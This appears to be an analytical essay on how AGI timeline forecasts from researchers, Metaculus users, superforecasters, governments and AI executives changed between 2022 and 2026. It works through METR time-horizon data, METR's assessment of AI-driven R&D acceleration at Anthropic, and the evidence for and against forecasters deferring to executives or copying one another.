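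The office's reference list includes none of the AI Impacts surveys, Metaculus questions or superforecaster panels. If British officials moved toward earlier dates, they probably did not copy those forecasts. Measurements and expert advice are more likely influences, though the workshop experts may well have known the forecasts.

Company statements have a smaller role. The office cites Sam Altman when it reports that AI companies "confidently asserted they know how to build" AGI, but immediately adds that experts disagree about what is needed. It uses his claim as evidence of what the companies are trying to do rather than of when they will succeed. Only one of the 16 reviewers, Shane Legg, works at Google DeepMind, so a leading AI company had a chance to comment on the scenarios.

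The office's report is based on measurements, but at least one of them is old. In the introduction, the office writes that the length of software task AI can complete rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, so the length doubled about every three months. An annex gives the doubling time as seven months. Even if the starting date should be March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, the doubling time is under five months. A planner who used only the annex would expect noticeably slower progress than the office's newer figures imply.

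### American statements

The British scenarios also contain something close to an official American timescale. The Government Office for Science cites a 2025 publication by the Federal Reserve Board, the governing body of the US central bank, for the claim that only American or Chinese labs have the means to achieve AGI in the next five years. This is a judgement about who could build AGI that soon and is not a forecast that anyone will.

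FAS's *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes discussions, organised by a think tank, among experts and two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The participants did not settle on a date for AGI. They broadly agreed that increasingly autonomous AI could threaten security and economic stability, "even if timelines remain uncertain". They thought the risks would grow as systems gained abilities, rather than depend on a single milestone. These conclusions are not a finding of Congress.

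In September 2026, American leaders used the phrase "super intelligence", which refers to something beyond AGI. This does not by itself show that the government expected such a system soon, since the phrase specifies no date and politicians may choose a term because it sounds important.

Executives now have direct access to the politicians who use this language. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined world leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026. Their survey for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found that almost 70% of the foreign-policy specialists who responded expected the leading AI labs to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. Many also worried that the labs would capture their regulators. If executives' dates influence governments,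 they are more likely to do so through meetings like the G7 summit than through the footnotes of official reports.

### Planning without agreeing on a date

In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues advise policymakers to use AGI forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, instead of building a plan around one year. RAND started the review itself and funded it from its own income and donations, so it is a research institute's work, not a US government assessment.

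They compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001. Military planners prepare for such events without first agreeing on a probability, because the consequences would be severe and preparation takes time. On this view, officials have reason to prepare for AGI before deciding whether it will arrive within one to four years, because the executives who expect this are credible and the government would be unprepared if they were right.

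The comparison is limited because preparing for everything is expensive and governments have to choose. Sarma and colleagues partly address this by matching each decision to the evidence it needs. They say safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while help for displaced workers can wait for signs in the labour market. Investment in innovation should continue whatever the forecast. Under this approach, a government would need an early date for only some decisions.

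They also want forecasters to ask more useful questions. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. Two conditional forecasts, one with the policy and one without it, would show the difference.

In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues accept that AI progress could stall because of technical limits, a shortage of computing power or a public backlash, but they largely assume that it will continue. The OECD and the British government each describe a slowdown in detail, so their scenarios are a better basis for testing whether a policy would be wasteful if AGI came late.

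The review gives 2047 as the latest researcher median for HLMI, but a newer figure of 2042 replaced it within months. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators continuously.

They suggest concrete triggers for reconsidering plans that assume a late date. One is AI automating more than half of AI research. Another is AI completing, without help, software projects that would take people several weeks. Around the time the review came out, in April 2026, Epoch AI published evidence that AI could already do *some* coding tasks of that length. The British government cites this evidence in its June scenarios. It is unclear whether this met the second trigger, because Sarma and colleagues' summary does not specify how many such projects AI must complete or how reliably. A government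 that adopted these triggers would have to settle those details in advance, or its officials could end up arguing about them as forecasters argue about AGI.

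## The evidence behind the revisions

The evidence that moved AGI forecasts became more systematic between 2022 and 2026, but harder for outsiders to check. Forecasters reacted first to chatbots that anyone could try, then to measurements of how long a task AI can complete. In November 2026, many of them reacted to a report on research inside Anthropic, which kept most of the key data secret. None of this evidence includes a date for AGI, so each forecaster had to assume how much further AI has to go, and people who saw the same results could arrive at very different dates.

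### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 could complete tasks that take about four minutes. METR only calculated those figures later, so forecasters in 2023 had to rely on their own use of the models and on benchmark scores, which are easy to misread. Language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out.

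Both releases fall between the AI Impacts surveys of summer 2022 and autumn 2023, so they are the obvious explanation for the 13-year fall in the researchers' median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though this is an inference from timing. Samotsvety's forecasters did give their reasons in January 2023, including time spent using the newest systems.

This explanation fits the Metaculus dates less well, because they fell mostly before ChatGPT was released. The more likely cause is the language and image models of the previous two years, which participants in the 2022 tournament also cited. Researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in summer 2022 could have seen most of the same models, but they dated HLMI only one year earlier than respondents had in 2016, while the Metaculus dates had moved earlier by well over a decade.

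GPT-4 showed that developers could still make language models much more capable, but not how many more such improvements AGI would take or whether anyone could afford them.

### Reasoning models and the cooler mood of 2025

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out in December 2024 and could complete programming tasks of about 40 minutes. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, so developers can get better results by letting it work longer, as well as by building a larger model.

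Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed. It fitted several curves to each of four capability measures, including a straight line and a curve that keeps getting steeper, and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that matches past data but predicts new data poorly. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. A new technique can raise the rate of progress once without making it rise again, so the acceleration is only weak evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

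The models released later in 2025 had a cooler reception, and some forecasts moved later. The Metaculus record mostly rules out GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August, as the cause. The median date for general AI moved about 38 months later between February and October, but about 27 months of that shift had occurred by 9 August, two days after the release. The date for weakly general AI moved slightly earlier between mid-July and the end of August.

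The progress METR measured did not slow down either. GPT-5 could complete tasks of about three hours, more than four times as long as o1 had managed eight months earlier. That means task length doubled in less than four months, faster than in previous years. Metaculus users were moving their dates later while progress on one of the best available measures was speeding up. They may have had good reasons to doubt that completing longer software tasks brings AGI closer, but they could not have based the later dates on METR's data.

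### How METR measures a time horizon

AI models master most benchmarks within a few years, so no single test covers both the weak models of 2019 and the strong ones of 2025. In March 2025, METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and measured each task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs, which puts all three sets on one scale. The easiest set has 66 short software tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds. RE-Bench, one of the harder sets, has problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

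METR then records which tasks a model completes and fits a curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon h is the value of t at which this chance is 50%. The exponent b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Substituting 27 minutes and 80% into the formula gives b ≈ 0.58. The curve then implies a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task, 43% for an eight-hour task and 30% for a 20-hour task. A horizon of nearly five hours doesn't mean that the model can work unsupervised for a morning, because it fails half of the tasks of that length.

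| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 to 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures come from METR and from Understanding AI's account of METR's chart. They vary slightly between editions because METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and corrected its calculation in March, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

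The horizon grew at least 270-fold in about three years, from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview. That is at least eight doublings, or an average of one every four and a half months or less. It doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, then about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6.

### Doubling times and the end of the scale

METR originally estimated that the time horizons of models released from 2019 onwards doubled every seven months. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this. In January 2026, with data on more models, METR found doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

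These differences greatly affect forecasts. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, but 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. For AI to complete half of the software tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours, that horizon has to double 3.8 times. This would happen in January 2027 on the faster trend and in spring 2028 on the slower one.

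The same data once supported later dates. In 2025, Second Thoughts complained that people had misread METR's paper as confirming AGI within five years, when it was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour. If that horizon doubled every seven months, AI would not reach month-long tasks until mid-2029. The argument was reasonable, but it depended on the slower, seven-month trend continuing.

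In early 2026, a METR employee described a similar mistake in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within a month, the employee felt their forecasts for software engineering were "much too conservative". Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours that spring.

METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that to estimate it. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the halfway point lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve and a handful of results. This problem had already appeared with Opus 4.5, when METR's upper limit for the horizon was more than 20 hours. METR attributed this to noise from limited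 test data. Adding longer tasks is the natural solution, but foxphilip writes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that they are increasingly expensive to build and validate.

METR's time horizons influenced several groups. The AI Futures Project built its early models on them, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast them, and British officials cited them in their scenarios. They cannot have influenced the most recent published AI Impacts survey, because its respondents answered in December 2024, three months before METR published the method.

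No time horizon corresponds to AGI. METR's tasks come from software and research engineering, and they have clear instructions and results that METR can score. Even a horizon of a year would therefore not show that AI could manage a hospital or win a court case.

### Anthropic's figures for its own automation

Benjamin Todd considered several explanations for the jump in Anthropic's results in early 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's capabilities index and may simply have caught up. It may also have spent unusually heavily on training. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. Such spending would bring later progress forward, but the company could not keep increasing it at the same rate. AI might also have been learning general skills that help with long tasks of every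 kind, or it might have made Anthropic's researchers about three times as productive. Only these last two explanations would justify a much earlier AGI date, and Todd did not believe the one about productivity.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Todd extends this trend and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and perhaps to have nearly automated it by the end of that year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and six months is a short period from which to project another year.

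The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document Anthropic published with the model that same month, seems to contradict this. Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. But a large share of work led by AI need not mean a large speed-up. Suppose AI takes over 26% of the work completely, at no cost in time, and people do the rest as slowly as before. The work then takes 74% as long, and the speed-up is

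1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

AI also helps with the work it doesn't lead, so the true figure should be higher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports the card's estimate of a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5, which is compatible with both the 26% and the absence of a doubling.

Anthropic was less certain in private than in public that the speed-up from AI was below a factor of two. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and the company added that the factor might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic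 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as a warning level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

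### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR did this work as part of a larger investigation published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They also examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, staff surveys, and counts of code produced. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

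The central calculation uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. METR compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = growth rate since October 2025 / growth rate before

The result was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), meaning that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. This surprised even forecasters who already expected rapid progress. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4% chance.

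The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made other reasonable analytical choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

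The result also depends on unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. The system card for its Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Someone looking only at released models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same.

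METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is much less certain, because METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.45 instead of about 1.7.

The staff's own estimates are far higher. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual productivity is not the same as the company's productivity. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

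Even if the 12 were accurate, the company could still be moving much more slowly. Imagine that AI makes part of the research process 12 times faster but does nothing for the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish. If the unaffected part originally took 55% of the time, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (0.55 + 0.45/12) ≈ 1.7

which happens to match the contribution METR attributes to AI. The 55% is only an illustration, but it shows how large individual gains can shrink across a company. In an August 2025 study, before most of this acceleration, Anthropic's engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, according to Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*.

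METR's view of the next year may matter more to forecasters than its estimate of the past year. It found no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the following 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it says it is not confident in this conclusion.

Outsiders cannot easily judge that conclusion. METR's evaluators say in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about it.

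Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a commercial reason to welcome a finding of rapid progress. METR's independence reduces that worry but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic chose what the public could see.

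METR also says its estimate of the acceleration could be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or if the index exaggerates progress by favouring tasks that are easy to check. The estimate could be too low if recent growth is still speeding up, or if the index misses some of the models' practical impact, as it has at times before.

### Unreliable agents and slow adoption

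The case for later dates rests mainly on how often AI still fails. Opus 4.5's 80% time horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, and the gap widens at higher success rates. Extending its curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds. This extrapolation goes too far beyond the data to take literally, but it illustrates why a model with a long 50% horizon can be a poor substitute for an employee whose mistakes are expensive.

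Reliability has also been improving. The Forecasting Research Institute reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, about seven times that of Opus 4.5, though METR changed its task suite between the two measurements. Low reliability is therefore a good reason to date AGI later than the 50% horizons suggest, but not a good reason to assume that reliability will stay low.

AI does worse on complete jobs than on METR's tasks. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI still failed more than 95% of remote freelance projects, and questions whether AI gains abilities in sudden surges, as METR's work had suggested. METR's curve implies slower gains than the word "surge" suggests. With Opus 4.5's value for the curve's slope, b, the horizon must double almost seven times for success on a task of fixed length to rise from 20% to 80%.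 This takes about two years if the horizon doubles every three and a half months, and about four if it doubles every seven.

Ramez Naam found much slower growth in OpenAI's internal data than METR's trend implies, which supports the same conclusion. The data also allow a rough comparison of success rates. A METR-style curve for Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, predicts 64% to 76% success on tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of such tasks on their own in October 2026.

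Part of the difference arises because the two figures concern different companies' models, and because a researcher may step in to save time when the agent would eventually have succeeded. But Mythos Preview was several months old by October, so newer models should have had an advantage. The comparison suggests that test results overstate how much of a researcher's ordinary work AI can do alone. This is consistent with METR's finding about Anthropic, where staff said AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people.

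Slow adoption by other businesses is harder to interpret. Firms have a strong reason to replace expensive staff with cheap software if they can, yet Todd noted in October 2026 that AI had not yet had a large effect on employment or economic growth. AI may still be too unreliable for most jobs, or firms may need years to reorganise around it. Anthropic is a useful test because it has little of the usual resistance to change, with staff who know the models well, use them constantly and get them before anyone else. Even so, its overall pace only about doubled. Most firms will probably gain less from the same models, at least until the work no longer needs human supervision.

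## Which groups closed the gap, and whether they followed one another

The gap between independent forecasters and AI executives has narrowed since 2022 almost entirely because the forecasters changed their dates. Published researchers moved their date 18 years earlier and Metaculus users moved theirs about 25 years earlier, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind moved his by about three. But Metaculus users had made their shift by the end of 2023, and their date has stayed within about three years of Hassabis's since then. The reasons forecasters give suggest that most of them reacted to AI systems and measurements rather than to executives' dates, though some deference to the executives is likely.

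### How far each group moved

Hassabis is the most useful executive for this comparison because he has forecast AGI throughout the period and his latest date is a median. The table treats his May 2023 forecast as 2033, his March 2025 forecast as 2032.5 (the middle of a range) and his January 2026 forecast as 2030. The comparison also has to use his 2023 date for 2022.

| Group and event | Earliest date | Latest date | Change in years | Change in Hassabis's date | Close enough to subtract? |
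|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published researchers, HLMI | 2060 (summer 2022) | 2042 (December 2024) | −18 | −0.5 | Roughly |
| Published researchers, FAOL | 2164 (summer 2022) | 2098 (December 2024) | −66 | −0.5 | No |
| Metaculus, general AI | Mid-2057 (2022) | September 2032 (March 2026) | −25 | −3 | Roughly |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | October 2042 (2022) | October 2027 (October 2025) | −15 | −3 | No, the test is far easier |
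| Superforecasters, AGI | About 2077 (October 2022) | About 2055 (spring 2026) | −22 | −3 | Roughly |
| Expert panels, AGI | About 2056 (October 2022) | 2057 or 2058 (spring 2026) | +1 or +2 | −3 | Roughly, but the experts come from different fields |
| Eli Lifland, superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 (before November 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) | −3 | No new date | No, the milestone is narrower |

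The superforecasters' dates are estimates. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AGI a 20.5% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100. A straight line between those points reaches 50% in about 2077. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave 2047, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, their date would be seven or eight years later if their forecasts were spread out like the experts'. The expert dates were estimated in the same two ways.

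We can measure how the gap between two forecasts changed even if their definitions don't match exactly. HLMI includes physical work and Hassabis's AGI does not, which makes the gap between them too large in every year. If that excess stays constant, subtracting one year's gap from another's removes it.

Even so, the FAOL comparison is still unreliable. Subtracting would show the gap narrowing by about 65 years, but the averaged FAOL curve rises so slowly that a small change of opinion moves its midpoint by decades.

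### Two cases worked through

For published researchers and HLMI, the gap was 2060 − 2033 = 27 years in 2022 and 2042 − 2032.5 = 9.5 years at the end of 2024. So

change in gap = −18 − (−0.5) = −17.5

The researchers' forecast moved 18 years toward Hassabis's, while his moved half a year away from theirs, so the gap narrowed by 17.5 years. The researchers therefore account for about 103% of the narrowing (18/17.5), and Hassabis for −3%.

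For Metaculus and general AI, the gap was 2057.5 − 2033 = 24.5 years in 2022 and 2032.7 − 2030 = 2.7 years in early 2026. The formula gives

change in gap = −24.8 − (−3) = −21.8

Metaculus users supplied 114% of the narrowing, and Hassabis −14%.

The Metaculus result changes completely if the comparison starts in 2023. By then users had moved their date to October 2031, 1.2 years earlier than the 2033 used for Hassabis. By early 2026 the users' date was 0.9 years later and his was three years earlier, a relative shift of 3.9 years that put the users' date 2.7 years after his. In the October 2026 copy of the question, the users' date had moved to November 2030. If Hassabis still says 2030, the two are less than a year apart.

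Researchers kept closing the gap after 2023. They moved their AGI dates five years earlier between October 2023 and December 2024, and again almost none of the narrowing came from changes in Hassabis's forecast.

### Other ways to do the subtraction

Measuring the years remaining until AGI, instead of the predicted date, gives the same narrowing between the researchers and Hassabis. The researchers' wait fell from 38 years to 18, and his fell from 10 years to 7.5, the midpoint of his five-to-ten-year range. The gap therefore shrank by 17.5 years, from 28 to 10.5, as before, because the two calendar years that passed shortened both waits equally. But Hassabis now appears to have moved 2.5 years instead of half a year, because this measure counts those two years as part of his change.

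Using a different executive changes the result more. Elon Musk gave 2028 or 2029 in July 2023 and 2025 in March 2024, so his date moved about 3.5 years earlier. The gap between him and the researchers fell by 14.5 years, from 31.5 to 17. The researchers' shift was 124% of that reduction, because Musk's date moved away from theirs and offset part of it. A similar calculation for Dario Amodei or Sam Altman over this period would be meaningless, because each changed the milestone he was predicting.

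The least certain input is Hassabis's first statement, "a few years, perhaps within a decade". The calculation used the outer limit. If he meant about 2028, his date moved 4.5 years *later* by March 2025, the gap narrowed by 22.5 years, and his change accounts for 20% of that narrowing, the largest share for an executive under any of these readings.

The gap also looks much smaller when we compare the years by which each group gives AGI a 25% chance. 80,000 Hours puts that year at 2026 for company leaders and about 2032 for researchers surveyed in 2023, a difference of about six years. The leaders' central estimates ranged from 2027 to 2030, 17 to 20 years before the researchers' median of 2047. Many researchers already took the executives' dates seriously as an early possibility, so the two groups disagreed less than we would think from their central estimates alone.

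### Five explanations and what each predicts

| Explanation | Order of moves | Reasons people give | When groups move apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independents deferred to executives | Executives move first and independents follow in the same direction | Executives' dates and statements | Briefly, until independents catch up |
| Executives retreated toward independents | Independents hold still while executives move later | Outside forecasts or missed deadlines | When executives regain confidence |
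| Both reacted to the same evidence | No fixed order, but moves cluster around new models and measurements | Particular models and test results | When groups see or weigh the evidence differently |
| Forecasters copied one another | A few prominent forecasters move first | Other forecasters' dates | Rarely among forecasters, though they may all leave the executives behind |
| Respondents or definitions changed | Dates jump when the sample or the wording changes | None needed | When only one group changes its sample or wording |

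These explanations can all be partly true, and different groups may have moved for different reasons.

### Deference to executives

The timing is consistent with published researchers deferring to the AI executives. Musk, Altman and Amodei all named early dates during 2024, and by December researchers had moved their HLMI date five years earlier. But the researchers had also watched AI improve for another year, and the survey results do not include their reasons.

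Metaculus users, by contrast, moved their date for general AI more than three years further into the future in the months after Altman and Amodei confidently gave early dates in January and February 2025. This suggests that the users were probably not deferring to the executives.

The clearest direct evidence that executives influenced forecasters comes from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey on AI in science that included 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. In their written explanations, panelists who gave high forecasts frequently cited a statement the chief executive of Google DeepMind had made that January. So at least some careful forecasters treat executives' remarks as evidence.

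How much the statement changed their forecasts is less clear. A panelist who already expected fast progress may have looked for a quotation to support that view. An executive can also reveal something about unreleased work, and a forecaster who takes that into account is not simply adopting the executive's opinion. The survey was about science, and the panel's experts still expect AGI decades later than Hassabis does.

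Autumn 2026 is a better test, because companies and an outside evaluator made similar claims two months apart. Amodei described much faster progress in September, and METR published its report on Anthropic in November. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates to 2027 and named the METR report as their single biggest source. They publish only every few months, so part of the change may date from September, but they still gave METR's report more weight than Anthropic's own statements.

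This is why thezvi complains that these forecasters should have believed the companies sooner. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi had already made major changes and needed only minor ones in November, as we would expect of someone who had given the companies' claims more credit earlier.

Discounting those claims can be reasonable. In an invented example, a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has doubled the pace of research at a company. She expects the company to claim a large speed-up 90% of the time if this is true and 60% of the time if it is not, since it has investors to impress. The company's claim therefore raises her estimate only to 27%. An outside evaluator then reports a doubling, which she would expect 80% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is not. That report raises her estimate from 27% to 75%. She can rationally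 react more strongly to the evaluator's report even though it repeats the company's claim.

Companies also influence forecasts through their data. One of Lifland and colleagues' November methods extrapolates Anthropic's published figures on the automation of its research, and gives a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Another extrapolates self-reported productivity gains, and gives mid-2028. A third uses the pace METR measured inside Anthropic, and gives July or September 2027. None of these methods uses Amodei's date, but all three would give dates that are too early if Anthropic's records and staff make its progress look faster than it is. Sarma and colleagues had already warned that the evidence on AI's role in AI research comes largely from laboratory staff, who have incentives to emphasise that role.

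Even so, simple deference cannot explain Lifland's current date. Before November, his date was about two years later than OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher, and now it is earlier. His milestone is also harder, because OpenAI's researcher would still work under human supervision.

### Executives moving later

Two executives moved their dates later. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Amodei moved the middle of his range for the "country of geniuses" from about mid-2026 to 2028. Between 2024 and 2026, Musk moved his date later by one or two years.

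This did not close the gap, because Metaculus users were moving later too. Their date for general AI went from April 2030 in February 2025 to September 2032 in March 2026. The distance between them and Amodei grew from 3.8 years to 4.7:

change in gap = 2.4 − 1.5 = +0.9

The executives also moved their dates later by too little to explain much of the narrowing gap, since researchers and Metaculus users moved theirs by roughly 20 years. Amodei did not say that outside forecasts had persuaded him.

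### Reactions to the same evidence

If executives and independents react to the same evidence, their forecasts should change direction at about the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasts from 14 people and organisations and the Metaculus community, including Amodei and Hassabis. FutureSearch, which offers AI forecasting tools, includes its own forecast. Most of the group moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Amodei moved his date later, as did Metaculus, Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

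An executive therefore changed his forecast in the same direction as several of his independent critics, which is hard to explain if one side was simply adopting the other's view. FutureSearch attributes the changes to ChatGPT, then to less impressive releases from xAI, Meta and Google, and then to rapid progress at Anthropic.

The comparison's author chose the forecasters partly for their track records and admits that treating some of their definitions as the same is "a bit of a stretch". The chart rounds every forecast to one of four dates, so it cannot show who moved first within each period.

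The reasons forecasters published also suggest that they were responding to new AI systems more than deferring to others. When the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April 2026, it cited new METR data and how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. Samotsvety's members had likewise cited the newest systems in January 2023. They also mentioned Microsoft's talks with OpenAI, which is closer to deference because the talks are evidence of what a well-informed company believed.

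Shared evidence does not explain all the changes in forecasts. Metaculus users and researchers reacted very differently to the models of 2022, and in 2025 the users moved their dates later even though METR was measuring faster progress. People may have weighed the evidence differently, but that could explain almost any pattern. It is a more convincing explanation where forecasters cited the evidence when they changed their dates.

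FutureSearch argues that a forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she expects to move earlier next year, she already has a reason to move earlier now. Published researchers have dated HLMI earlier in every new round of the AI Impacts survey since 2016, which suggests that they have been slow to react to evidence. The pattern doesn't prove this, because the survey asks different people each time and a run of surprising progress could produce the same result.

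Shared evidence also makes agreement between groups less informative. Sarma and colleagues argue that movement toward earlier dates across independent methods strengthens the signal. That would be right if the methods were truly independent. If k forecasts have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about as much as

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent ones. With five forecasts and a correlation of 0.7, that is only 1.3. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI forecasts, but five groups that all watched GPT-4 and read METR's reports cannot count as five separate confirmations.

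### Copying among forecasters

Metaculus' scoring has rewarded users for copying the community forecast. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, judged that a new user could reach the site's top 100 within a few months just by entering the community median on every question. Lawsen was a top-50 forecaster on the site.

They also proved that copying the average forecast helps a user when a site compares each user's score with everyone else's. Suppose three people forecast 20%, 50% and 80%. Whether or not the event happens, their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64 in some order, with an average of 0.31. Someone who knows nothing about the question can enter the average forecast of 50% and score 0.25, which is better than the group's average score.

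But this kind of copying keeps a community near its previous median. Sempere and Lawsen argue that it makes forecasts slow to respond to new information, especially because people who copy seldom return to update their forecasts. Copying could have delayed the fall in Metaculus' AGI date, but could not have started it.

Copying between groups is a more plausible way for early dates to spread. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post from the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people treat each other's views as independent when everything they know about timelines may come from the same ten or so people. They would then become too confident, because they would hear the same opinion repeated and count it as several. This is only a suspicion, but there are examples. One team in the 2022 tournament considered deferring to Metaculus, and a METR researcher's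 timeline model was a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's.

*Experts' earning forecasts* tests for herding among financial analysts by comparing the size of their errors with the spread of their forecasts. If analysts agreed because they all had the same good information, their forecasts should be accurate as well as similar. But their errors were about ten times as large as their disagreements for companies in the American S&P index, and about seven times as large in the European Union. Their information was too poor to justify such close agreement, so they were probably following one another.

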